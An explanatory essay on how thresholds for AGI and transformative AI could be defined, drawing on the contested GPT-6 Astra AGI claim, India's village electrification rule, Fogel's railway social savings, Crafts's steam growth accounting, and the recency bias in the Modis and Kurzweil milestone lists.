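# How to define thresholds for transformative AI and other milestones of technological change

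## What a technological threshold is and why its importance seems to fade

A technological threshold is a line people draw in advance so they can later tell whether a technology has reached it. Forecasters, governments and companies now draw such lines for artificial intelligence, mostly around two events. One is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though the field has never agreed on a definition. The other is the arrival of transformative AI, which means AI that causes a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both lines are hard to draw, partly because people judge a technology's importance against the world they live in. An important technology changes that world, so what looked decisive beforehand soon looks ordinary.

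In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by announcing a new age. Axios (2026) headlined its report *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, using the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence. Experts interviewed by Information Age (2026) for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* disputed the claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge any system by. The two sides disagreed partly about what Astra could do and partly about what would count as AGI, and they shared no written threshold that could settle the matter.

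### Milestones and thresholds

A milestone is an event or achievement that people single out as marking a stage in technological change, usually once they can see what followed. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and computing engineers, has run a milestones programme since 1983 and puts up a bronze plaque for each achievement it honours. Any member can propose an achievement, but it must be at least twenty-five years old, and the History Committee must recommend it and the Board of Directors must approve it.

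A technological threshold is a criterion, stated in advance, for deciding when a milestone has been reached. The people who set it commit to it before they know what will meet it or whether they will like the result.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

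OpenAI judged that the same model, Astra, had crossed a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. A model reaches the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level and withheld its most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers. The AGI claim, by contrast, didn't require anyone to do anything. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman himself calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing.

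A few milestones need no threshold because nobody could miss them. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives the atomic bomb as an example. Its explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and it quickly affected the war and world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor quick to have such effects. An AI system's effects depend on how people later build it into products and institutions, so in their view it makes sense to call a system AGI only in retrospect.

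If they are right, the label is of little use to anyone who has to act beforehand. Their argument still leaves room for narrower thresholds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, recommends that governments watch for AI capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, instead of waiting for an AGI threshold.

### What people use thresholds for

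Forecasters need thresholds because no one can judge whether a forecast is right until someone has said what would make it right. Small differences in how a threshold is worded can change the forecast a lot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Their median for the similar-sounding "full automation of labor" was 2116, which is 69 years later.

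Planners use thresholds to decide when to change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems that do more than half of AI research. If either appears, they argue, a government should revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is decades away. Such a threshold can be rough, since the planner who wrote it also interprets it.

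Vague thresholds cause more trouble in regulation and contracts, because the parties have conflicting interests in whether a threshold has been crossed. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that nobody can rule on a regulatory trigger or contractual entitlement that depends on AGI until someone has defined AGI, and that who gets to define it is currently decided informally. Microsoft and OpenAI nevertheless wrote the term into their partnership agreement, as Scientific American reported in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025).

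### The five parts of a definition

Every threshold definition has five parts, even if some are unstated: the quantity measured, the baseline, the cut-off, whether the technology must be in use, and who decides. India's rule for when a village counts as electrified is a good everyday example because the government announced in 2018 that every village met it, and reporters then went to see what that meant in practice.

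The quantity that determines whether a village counts as electrified has changed twice. Before October 1997, a village counted if anyone used electricity within its boundaries "for any purpose whatsoever", according to *Definition of Electrified Village*, a notice from the Uttar Pradesh power distributor DVVNL, so a single pump in a field was enough. From October 1997, the electricity had to be used in the inhabited part of the village. Since 2004–05, the main quantity has been the share of households with electricity. The village must also have a transformer and distribution lines, including in the hamlet where its poorest residents live, and public places such as schools and health centres must have power.

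A baseline is the date or state of the world from which a change is measured. The Indian government's last village electrification campaign started from 1 April 2015, when the states listed 18,452 villages without electricity, according to the Ministry of Power's *Electrification of Villages* (2017), a reply to parliament. Measured from that baseline, the campaign was fully completed, but it covered about 3% of all India's villages, which numbered almost 600,000 in the 2011 census.

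The cut-off is the value at which the threshold counts as crossed, here 10% of households. A village of 200 homes crosses the threshold when 20 are connected, provided it meets the other conditions.

The rule takes almost no account of actual use. The ministry told parliament that the definition contains no minimum supply, so a village with power for two hours a day has the same status as one with power all day. Supply varies considerably in practice. Using government data, Nazmi (2019) found in *India election 2019*, a fact-check for the BBC, that just under half of villages had more than 12 hours of domestic electricity a day and a third had between 8 and 12.

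India's central government wrote the rule for counting a village as electrified, and the states report which of their villages satisfy it. The Ministry of Power relied on the states' reports when it stated that all inhabited villages were electrified as of 28 April 2018. In the United States, by contrast, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation, dates recessions under NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, so the government does not judge its own record.

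Common definitions of AGI leave most of these parts blank. OpenAI has described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson replied by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Aguilera Briones calls such gaps hidden parameters and holds that they largely determine whether AGI is judged to have arrived. A reader who compares AI with an average adult on a written exam will conclude that AGI arrived some time ago, while one who compares it with the best specialist in each field over a year of unsupervised work may conclude that it has not arrived yet.

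### Capability definitions and impact definitions

Whether a definition requires actual use matters enough in AI that the two kinds of definition have their own names. A capability definition depends on what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Most definitions of AGI are of this type. An impact definition, such as that of transformative AI, depends on what AI changes in the world. Sarma and colleagues place deployment between the two as a separate stage, because a system may have an ability before firms use it, and firms may use it before society visibly changes.

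In practice, people confuse descriptions of a machine with descriptions of the state of the world. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This reads like a description of a machine, but Kapoor and Narayanan object that it describes the state of the world. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which can't be determined by testing the system in a laboratory.

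Defining a threshold by capability gives an earlier but less certain signal than defining it by impact. Evaluators can test a capability on the day a model is released, but the ability may go unused for years or fail outside the test. An impact leaves much less doubt about whether the technology matters, but by the time anyone can measure it, it is too late to prepare.

Differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of them. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, compares AGI to a cloud, which people can usefully point to from a distance but not from inside. Toner thinks today's systems are inside. Their abilities are uneven, so a model can meet one definition and fall far short of another. By early 2026, serious people had already declared AGI on three separate dates, while others thought it was a decade or more away. Part of the confusion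 is that "general" and "intelligent" are separate scales. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

### Four reasons why importance seems to fade

Even if someone specifies all five parts of a threshold and a technology crosses it, people may see the crossing as unimportant a few years later, for at least four reasons.

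In what researchers call the AI effect, people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. People treated skill at chess as a sign of thinking until an IBM computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people change what counts as intelligence each time to reserve something for humans.

Falling prices can also make a technology seem less important. If the price of a technology drops by 90% and people buy five times as much of it, they spend half as much as before. Anyone who judges importance by spending will then see a decline even though use has multiplied, as happened with artificial light.

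Historical records also favor recent inventions. People who compile lists of great inventions tend to know the last few decades best and include more from them, so an older achievement makes up a smaller part of each new list. IEEE's twenty-five-year wait is one guard against this.

The baseline also moves, because people adapt. When machines take over a task, its price falls and workers shift to tasks that machines cannot yet do, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan call humans "a moving target". A threshold set at "most economically valuable work" can move further away as machines approach it, because the work that keeps its value is increasingly work that only people can do.

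### Badly chosen, or only taken for granted

When people say that a threshold turned out not to matter, they may mean that it was badly chosen, so crossing it never brought what anyone wanted. They may also mean that crossing it did bring what people wanted, but everyone has since got used to it. One way to tell these complaints apart is to imagine reversing the crossing.

An Indian village could count as electrified with only a tenth of its homes connected. If its power line were cut, the other nine-tenths of households would lose nothing at home. In a village where every house has had round-the-clock power for ten years, people may no longer think of electrification as an event, but their pumps, refrigerators and phones would all stop without electricity. The 10% rule was a poor guide to whether people had electricity in their lives, but a better guide to whether the lines were there to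 connect them. Nazmi found that by March 2019, after a separate programme for households, official data showed only 19,753 homes in the country still without a connection.

A narrow threshold can be a good choice if the broader change tends to follow from it. Norway wanted all new cars sold from 2025 to be zero-emission (Fortune, 2025). Electric cars made up 95.9% of new registrations that year, and the director of the country's road-traffic information body called the target achieved, according to electrive's *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway* (2026). The share was still about four percentage points short of the target, and about two in three cars on Norwegian roads still burned fossil fuel. But if the change in sales lasts, most cars on the road will eventually be electric too, as owners replace their old ones.

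It is harder to imagine the crossing undone with tests of AI, because nothing depends on a test score. It helps more to check what was written before the test was passed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests for AI, reports that Astra scored up to 99.9% on the foundation's latest test, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to go on needing more moves than people. Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call the model AGI. It had made clear when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so critics have little basis for attributing its refusal to the AI effect. OpenAI attached no such conditions to its phrase "generally smarter than humans", so when Brockman and his critics disagree about Astra, neither side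 can show that the other has changed its standard.

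## How the importance of steam, railways and electric light was measured

The importance of steam, railways and electric light is easier to judge than that of GPT-6 Astra because their effects are on record. Economic historians have two centuries of data on prices, wages and output, but they still disagree about how important these technologies were, largely because they measure different things. Railways are a standard example of a technology that remade an economy, yet by one famous calculation, the United States of 1890 could have shipped its goods without them at a cost of less than 5% of its income.

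### General purpose technologies

Economists call steam power and electricity general purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria for the term in a 1995 paper: many sectors use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes innovation more worthwhile for its users. This last property creates a feedback loop. A better electric motor gives toolmakers a reason to redesign their machines, the new machines increase demand for motors, and motor makers then have more reason to improve the motor again.

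Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed a similar test in a 2005 book. As *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) describes it, a general purpose technology has much room for improvement at first, and eventually has wide use, many uses and many spillovers, which are benefits to people other than its makers and buyers. Wide use and many uses are separate requirements because a technology can meet the first without the second, as the light bulb does by being in nearly every household but only giving light.

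Steam engines had room for improvement. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that the coal needed for a given amount of power fell from about 30 pounds in the engines before James Watt's to 12.5 in Watt's own, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Steam engines came into wide use slowly. In 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, they supplied only as much power in Britain as water wheels did. In 1870, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

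Steam's spillovers also came late. According to the research Crafts draws on, steam did little for textile technology before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances for other sources of power. After 1850, the Corliss engine, which burned less fuel and ran more evenly, helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster. Steamships also made international trade cheaper. Steam probably belongs in the class, but an observer applying the criteria in 1800 would have had to leave it out or guess.

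Electricity is an easier case. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expand their test to six characteristics and go through them one by one:

- **It develops together with supporting technologies.** Cheap generation gave people a reason to build transmission networks.
- **It makes other inventions possible.** A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one central shaft, and the hungriest machines had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange them in the order of the work.
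- **Some of those inventions transform society.** The rearranged factory led to Ford's assembly line, cheap cars and suburbs.
- **It has no close substitute.** Without electricity, people could replace the telephone with semaphore and fast mail, but they would have nothing to replace the computer.
- **It has a wide range of applications.** A power failure across a city makes these obvious.
- **It starts out crude.** People experimented with electricity and magnetism for about two hundred years before the telegraph.

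The main objection to the category of general purpose technologies is that its criteria are too loose. The economic historian Alexander Field pointed out that a felt-tipped pen has many purposes but matters little, whereas the cotton gin had one purpose and mattered a great deal. Bekar and colleagues reply that pens don't qualify because they have close substitutes, and that nobody claimed all important inventions were general purpose technologies. This rules out the pen, but it doesn't establish how many substitutes are too many or how wide a technology's range of uses must be. The three economists accept that the distinction is a matter of degree. They think the electronic computer clearly wasn't a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was in 1990, but that it didn't become one at any particular moment in between.

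Researchers therefore end up with very different lists of general-purpose technologies. Some count only steam, electricity and perhaps computing since the Industrial Revolution. Bekar and colleagues also include the railway, the laser and the three-masted sailing ship. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried a more objective test using patents. They found that later patents from a wide range of industries cited chemical inventions more than electrical ones, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues answer, convincingly, that the inventor of an electrical appliance has no reason to cite a patent on electricity. But they also hold that evidence of this kind can never rule a technology out, only fail to show that it qualifies. Theorists can accept that, but people who want to settle a forecast or a contract cannot, because the side claiming that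 a technology qualifies could never be shown to be wrong.

Whether a technology belongs to the class is also a poor guide to its effect on economic growth. Lasers meet all six criteria, but they fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. Even electricity had uneven effects. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, a study of manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. Economic historians therefore had to measure directly how much a technology was worth.

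### What the economy would have lost without railways

Robert Fogel measured the importance of American railways in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Most historians then thought the railways had been indispensable, citing how completely they had taken over transport. Fogel thought this proved very little. If railways had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, shippers would have moved all their goods to rail, and the country would have gained almost nothing.

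He asked instead how much more it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places in 1890 without railways. Economists call the difference the social saving:

**social saving = (unit cost without the technology − unit cost with it) × quantity actually used**

*Social Savings* (Leunig 2010), a review of the method, gives an example. If a million people each pay $8 for something that would have cost them $10 before an innovation, the social saving is $2 million. Researchers usually state the saving as a share of national income.

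The result depends heavily on what people would have used instead. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the railways would have saved more than a third of American national income. But America also had rivers and canals, and Fogel argued that it would have dug more canals without railways. He studied the terrain as a canal engineer would and proposed 37 new canals totalling about 5,000 miles.

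Fogel made several separate estimates for 1890, each as a share of gross national product (GNP, the income a country's residents earn from production). His estimate for carrying farm products from the Midwest to the East and South was 0.6%, according to the economic historian Lance Davis's review essay on the book. For shorter journeys within regions, Fogel's direct estimate was 2.8% before allowing for extra canals and better roads, and 1.2% after. He then roughly extended the calculation to all other freight, but not to passengers, and concluded that the total could not exceed 4.7%.

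Davis summed up the finding by saying that without railways, Americans would not have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March. A three-month delay fits the lower estimates better than the 4.7%, because even an economy growing by 4% a year would take more than a year to make up a loss of 4.7%.

The method also showed that the busiest railways were not the most valuable. Albert Fishlow, in a similar study of an earlier period, attributed only 8% of the total saving to the trunk lines. They carried heavy traffic, but mostly along routes that already had good water transport. A branch line to a place that previously only wagons could reach saved far more per ton.

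Some critics thought the estimates too high, and others thought them too low. Those who thought them too high objected that Fogel counted everything people shipped in 1890, including goods that nobody would have sent at the higher price of shipping without railways. Leunig reports that Fogel later accepted the point. If a 1% rise in price cuts shipments by 1%, Fogel's figure for farm products falls by 28%. The overestimate is larger where railways cut prices more. For passenger travel in England and Wales in 1865, when going by train cost at most an eighth as much as going by stagecoach, the social saving is about 4.5 times the benefit to passengers by the standard economic measure.

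Other critics thought the estimates too low. Canals might have become congested if they had carried all the railways' traffic. Thomas Holmes, whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes in *Railroad Redux*, questioned Fogel's assumption that water transport would have been competitive. Paul David argued that cheap transport also let other industries grow large enough to cut their own costs, and that this could make the true benefit ten times as large. David gave no examples, but Leunig cites the Sears mail-order catalogue, which ran to 786 pages by 1897. Such a company needed a fast, reliable way to send small parcels all over the country.

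Fogel chose assumptions that made railways look valuable, so that a small result would be more persuasive. This counters the first group of critics' objections but not David's, because the 4.7% is a ceiling on what shippers saved and excludes Sears's savings on manufacturing and storage. The method also leaves out the movement of people from farms to factories, which Leunig considers at least as remarkable as nineteenth-century growth itself.

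Social savings is a clearly defined measure of a technology's importance, with an explicit baseline, and it counts only actual use. However, it has no cut-off above which a technology qualifies as important. Fogel considered 4.7% of GNP small, but someone else could reasonably call it enormous for one invention. The baseline can also change over time. Once lorries and good roads offer an alternative, a railway carrying the same freight as before has a smaller social saving, though its customers are no worse off.

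### Growth accounting and the late peak of steam

Fogel estimated the value of railways in a single year. Growth accounting follows a technology over time and estimates how much of the economy's growth came from it. In its simplest form:

**contribution to growth = share of costs × rate of productivity improvement**

An input that makes up 2% of the economy's costs and becomes 5% more productive each year adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. The two methods are closely related because, as Leunig explains, a social saving stated as a share of national income equals an industry's productivity gain multiplied by its share of the economy.

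Crafts used this relation to calculate steam's contribution in Britain. Running one horsepower of steam for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by the 9.659 million horsepower in use gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything produced in the country). Over forty years, that is roughly 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

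Crafts then added a second part, because a technology also raises output when each worker has more of it. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year over the same period, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, so the extra engines added another 0.09 percentage points. He repeated both calculations for earlier periods and for railways, which ran on steam. The results are contributions to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points.

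| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. In 1830, steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that water power remained the better choice for many users. High-pressure engines, which needed stronger boilers, became economical in textile mills only in the 1840s. Steam's contribution peaked in 1850–70, about a hundred years after Watt's invention, according to the 2004 published version of Crafts's paper.

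At its peak, steam contributed less to productivity growth than computers did between 1974 and 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had so little visible effect on the productivity statistics. Computing and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in that period. Part of the gap comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts puts this effect at a little under 0.2 points, which still leaves computers ahead. He suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers so soon.

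These figures are too low in one respect and too high in another. They omit spillovers, which would probably raise the later periods most and make the peak look later still. They also assume that the money and labour that went into steam would otherwise have stood idle, when some of it would have gone into better water wheels or canals. The contribution that growth accounting attributes to steam is therefore larger than what the economy would have lost without it.

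A contribution of 0.38 points adds up if it continues, and the figures for 1830 to 1910 together imply that steam raised British output per worker by a little over a fifth. That is a lot for one technology, but far too little to explain the change in living standards since 1800. Steam made only a small contribution to the acceleration in British labour productivity, and it came late. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technological change as a whole, including the new equipment that came with it, accounts for all of that acceleration.

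### Why a technology fades from the accounts

The growth-accounting formula also helps explain how a technology can seem to lose importance while people come to rely on it more. An input that makes up 10% of all costs and improves by 10% a year adds one percentage point to annual growth, which in a rich country might be half the total. If the input then becomes so cheap that it makes up only 1% of costs, the same rate of improvement adds only 0.1 points.

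This can happen within a generation. If people bought the same amount of the input every year and spent the same on everything else, a 10% annual improvement would cut its share from 10% to 1% in about twenty-five years. Because it cost so little, firms would probably have designed new products and habits around it, and would suffer badly if it disappeared. The formula weights each input by what people pay for it, so it would give this one little weight however much firms needed it.

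A technology's effect on growth can also fade because the technology stops improving or spreading. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Output per hour grows faster while people are adopting bulbs. Once everyone has them, it stays at the higher level but grows at its old rate again. Baily and colleagues expect general purpose technologies to affect growth for longer, because they keep leading to new inventions.

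British railways faded in this second way. Their share of national output rose from 4% in 1850–70 to 6% in 1870–1910, yet their contribution to growth fell from 0.26 percentage points to 0.07. By 1870 the country had built most of the network it needed, and railway productivity was improving by 1% a year instead of 3.5%. Trains covered several times as much distance a year in 1900 as in 1860, but someone who looked only at growth would conclude that railways had become less important.

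Artificial light is the best-known case of an input becoming cheap. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light itself instead of the price of candles, lamps and bulbs. His unit was the lumen-hour, and a candle produces about 13 of these for each hour it burns. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood in prehistory would have produced 1,000 lumen-hours, as much as one modern bulb gives in 54 minutes.

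In Nordhaus's figures, which the website HumanProgress reproduces in *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, a sesame-oil lamp gave 0.06 lumens per watt, a whale-wax candle 0.1 and an early gas lamp 0.25. An electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, about ten times as much as the gas lamp. By 1990 an ordinary bulb gave 14, and a compact fluorescent of 1992 gave 68. Conventional price indexes did not capture most of this improvement because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuels, not the price of light. Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

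The formula gives light only a small contribution to growth, despite this large improvement. The American Institute for Economic Research reports Nordhaus's estimate that lighting became about 900 times as efficient between 1800 and 1992, or about 3.6% more efficient a year. According to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018), a typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s. If those shares held for the whole economy, light would have added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in 1800 and less than 0.04 in the 1990s, even at a constant rate of improvement.

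Light's share of spending probably fell in Britain, but it may not have fallen everywhere. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* estimates that by 2000 light cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, while each person used 6,500 times as much of it and GDP per head was 15 times higher. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled at most, and its share of income fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level. But Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites a calculation by the researcher Jeff Tsao that the world has spent a constant 0.72% of GDP on light for three hundred years.

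The difference depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Fouquet and Pearson found in later work that in late nineteenth-century Britain, a 1% fall in the price of light led people to use up to 1.7% more of it, so total spending on light rose. Demand became much less responsive to price in the twentieth century. A lower price therefore doesn't always shrink an input's share of GDP, and may do so only once people have most of what they want. Even if Tsao is right, though, people's use of light grew thousands of times over while its share of GDP stayed the same.

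### Six measures of the Industrial Revolution

Accounts of single technologies can make the whole Industrial Revolution look modest. Luke Muehlhauser looked instead at human well-being in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project that grew out of research for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. He chose aspects of well-being, charted the best available measure of each from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, and looked for points where the trend changed.

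Muehlhauser settled on six measures of human well-being: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses, the ability to make war, and the share of people living in a democracy. Although the ability to make war is not itself a form of well-being, he used it as a stand-in for technological power in general, reasoning that a society able to send bombs around the world in hours can send people and goods just as fast. Historians have also recorded it unusually well.

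All six measures turn sharply upwards shortly after 1800, and the charts show no similar turn at any other time in recorded history. Average life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it had reached about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per person had stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars, in 1990 prices, since ancient times. It reached 679 dollars in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

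Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, the First World War 0.8% and the Second World War 2.9%. The Second World War appears as a small kink in the line for world population, which then continues upwards as before. By this standard, even these disasters were not transformative, because the long-run trends recovered. The standard measures lasting changes to averages, so the suffering of the people who died barely affects it.

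The evidence is better for the wars than for the Black Death. Nobody has reliable yearly figures for medieval life expectancy or poverty, so Muehlhauser drew smooth, slowly rising lines to match what historians believe. A plague could not have shown up on those lines, however many people it killed. He acknowledges that real data would show sudden drops in life expectancy, but thinks it recovered quickly each time. He had real figures for the twentieth century, and the wars still did not have a lasting effect on the trends.

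Muehlhauser left out happiness and social ties such as trust and friendship because he found no long-run data on them. He tried to estimate the share of people who were not enslaved but gave up because different societies had too many forms of bondage to compare. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the most developed regions of East and West. His charts begin too late to include the agricultural revolution, his best candidate for a change of similar size. He assumes, but does not claim to prove, that industrialisation caused the improvements that followed it.

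Muehlhauser set no cut-off for how sharp a bend has to be. He didn't need one because the Industrial Revolution is visible at a glance, which helps explain why people later used it as a benchmark for transformative AI. A change a third as large, or one that improved only three of the measures, would be much harder to judge by eye.

### Judging technologies by their use

Muehlhauser's lines bend a generation after Watt's patent, and Crafts's figures for steam peak two generations after that. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that such delays look strange only because people date technologies by their invention. He wants historians to ask what people used, where and in what quantities. Such a history gives much more space to old technologies, which often keep spreading long after inventors and journalists lose interest in them.

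One of Edgerton's examples is steam, which was more important in 1900 than in 1800, although most people associate it with the eighteenth century. The horsepower figures in Crafts support him. British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower in 1800, about a fifth of the total from steam, water and wind. In 1907 they supplied 9.7 million, or 98%. Water power, which steam was supposedly replacing, almost doubled between 1800 and 1870 and was still above its 1800 level in 1907.

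Edgerton, like Fogel, thinks a technology's importance depends on how much better it was than the alternatives, not on how many people used it. But counting use at least puts a technology in the right period. Someone in 1760 predicting when steam power would arrive could have meant Watt's patent of 1769, the point around 1830 when steam caught up with water, or the two decades after 1850 when it added most to growth. Those dates are up to a century apart, and no one could have checked the prediction until the forecaster chose one.

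## Lists of historical milestones and their bias towards the recent

Historians can date steam power by its use because horsepower figures survive. No such record covers the whole of history, so people who want to know whether change is accelerating have often used lists of great events instead. They argue that if the events on a list get closer together over time, change must be accelerating. This argument fails if compilers notice recent events more readily than old ones, as they probably do.

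### How Modis and Kurzweil found a straight line

The best-known attempt began with the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who combined thirteen lists containing 302 dates in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). The lists included one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, one by Modis himself, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. The dates fell into clusters, and Modis treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone, giving twenty-eight in all. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both dated 1995.

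Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all twenty-eight were equally important, which gives:

**complexity added = constant ÷ years until the next milestone**

By this formula, a milestone that comes fifty years before the next one adds ten times as much complexity as one that comes five hundred years before the next. The calculation uses only the dates of the milestones.

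The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), bringing the number of lists to fifteen. He plotted the number of years until the next event against each event's age, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line, with gaps of hundreds of millions of years in the distant past and of decades near the present. Kurzweil read this as one continuous acceleration from biological evolution into technology. He expected it to lead to a "singularity" around 2045, when machines far more intelligent than people would transform human abilities.

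### How memory alone can produce the line

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, offers a simpler explanation. Someone who wants to fit both the dinosaurs and the Internet on one timeline will naturally mark it in powers of ten and spread events evenly along it. Even spacing on that kind of timeline means that each event is a fixed number of times older than the next one, say *k* times. If an event happened *t* years ago, the next one happened *t/k* years ago, and the gap between them is:

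**gap = t − t/k = t × (1 − 1/k)**

The gap is therefore always the same fraction of the event's age. On logarithmic axes this gives a straight line, whatever the true pace of change.

Suppose one great event has always happened every ten years, so the pace isn't accelerating. Someone compiling a list of milestones remembers recent events in detail but keeps only one event from each earlier period, and each period reaches three times as far back as the one after it.

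| Period (years ago) | Events that happened | Event the compiler keeps | Gap to the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810–2,430 | 162 | 2,430 years ago | 1,620 years |
| 270–810 | 54 | 810 years ago | 540 years |
| 90–270 | 18 | 270 years ago | 180 years |
| 30–90 | 6 | 90 years ago | 60 years |
| 10–30 | 2 | 30 years ago | 20 years |
| 0–10 | 1 | 10 years ago | – |

Every gap is two-thirds of the event's age, so Kurzweil's chart would show a straight line. Someone compiling a list in 1500 with the same habits would have produced the same table, with history speeding up towards 1500.

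Change may still have accelerated. Muehlhauser's charts of income and life expectancy, which don't depend on anyone's list of events, turn sharply upwards after 1800. But a milestone plot would look much the same whether or not change had accelerated, so it is poor evidence of acceleration.

The chart measures time backwards from the present, so its line also always heads towards a gap of zero between milestones at the moment someone draws it. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before his book came out. Extended to the previous month, the chart implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a plot, which shows only that change accelerated in the past. That answers the objection about weekly inventions, but it also means the chart cannot support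 a forecast for 2045.

### Whether the lists are independent

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit his argument. He answered that lists from many different sources produced the same line. This would be a good answer if the compilers had worked independently and had not shared a bias.

Modis (2006), who had collected the data, admits in *The Singularity Myth* that he had looked for independent lists and "did not succeed very well". Boyer had supplied his list without dates, so Modis added them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Modis says the other twelve lists heavily biased both lists. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen that he had already counted.

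Another weakness is that few of the raw lists, which Modis printed in full, cover recent history. If entries for the present day are left out, eight of the original thirteen contain nothing from the last thousand years, and every date in the last three hundred comes from Modis's own list or Boyer's. The compilers of those eight were interested in stars, fossils or early humans. The part of the line that covers modern technology therefore rests almost entirely on dates that one person chose.

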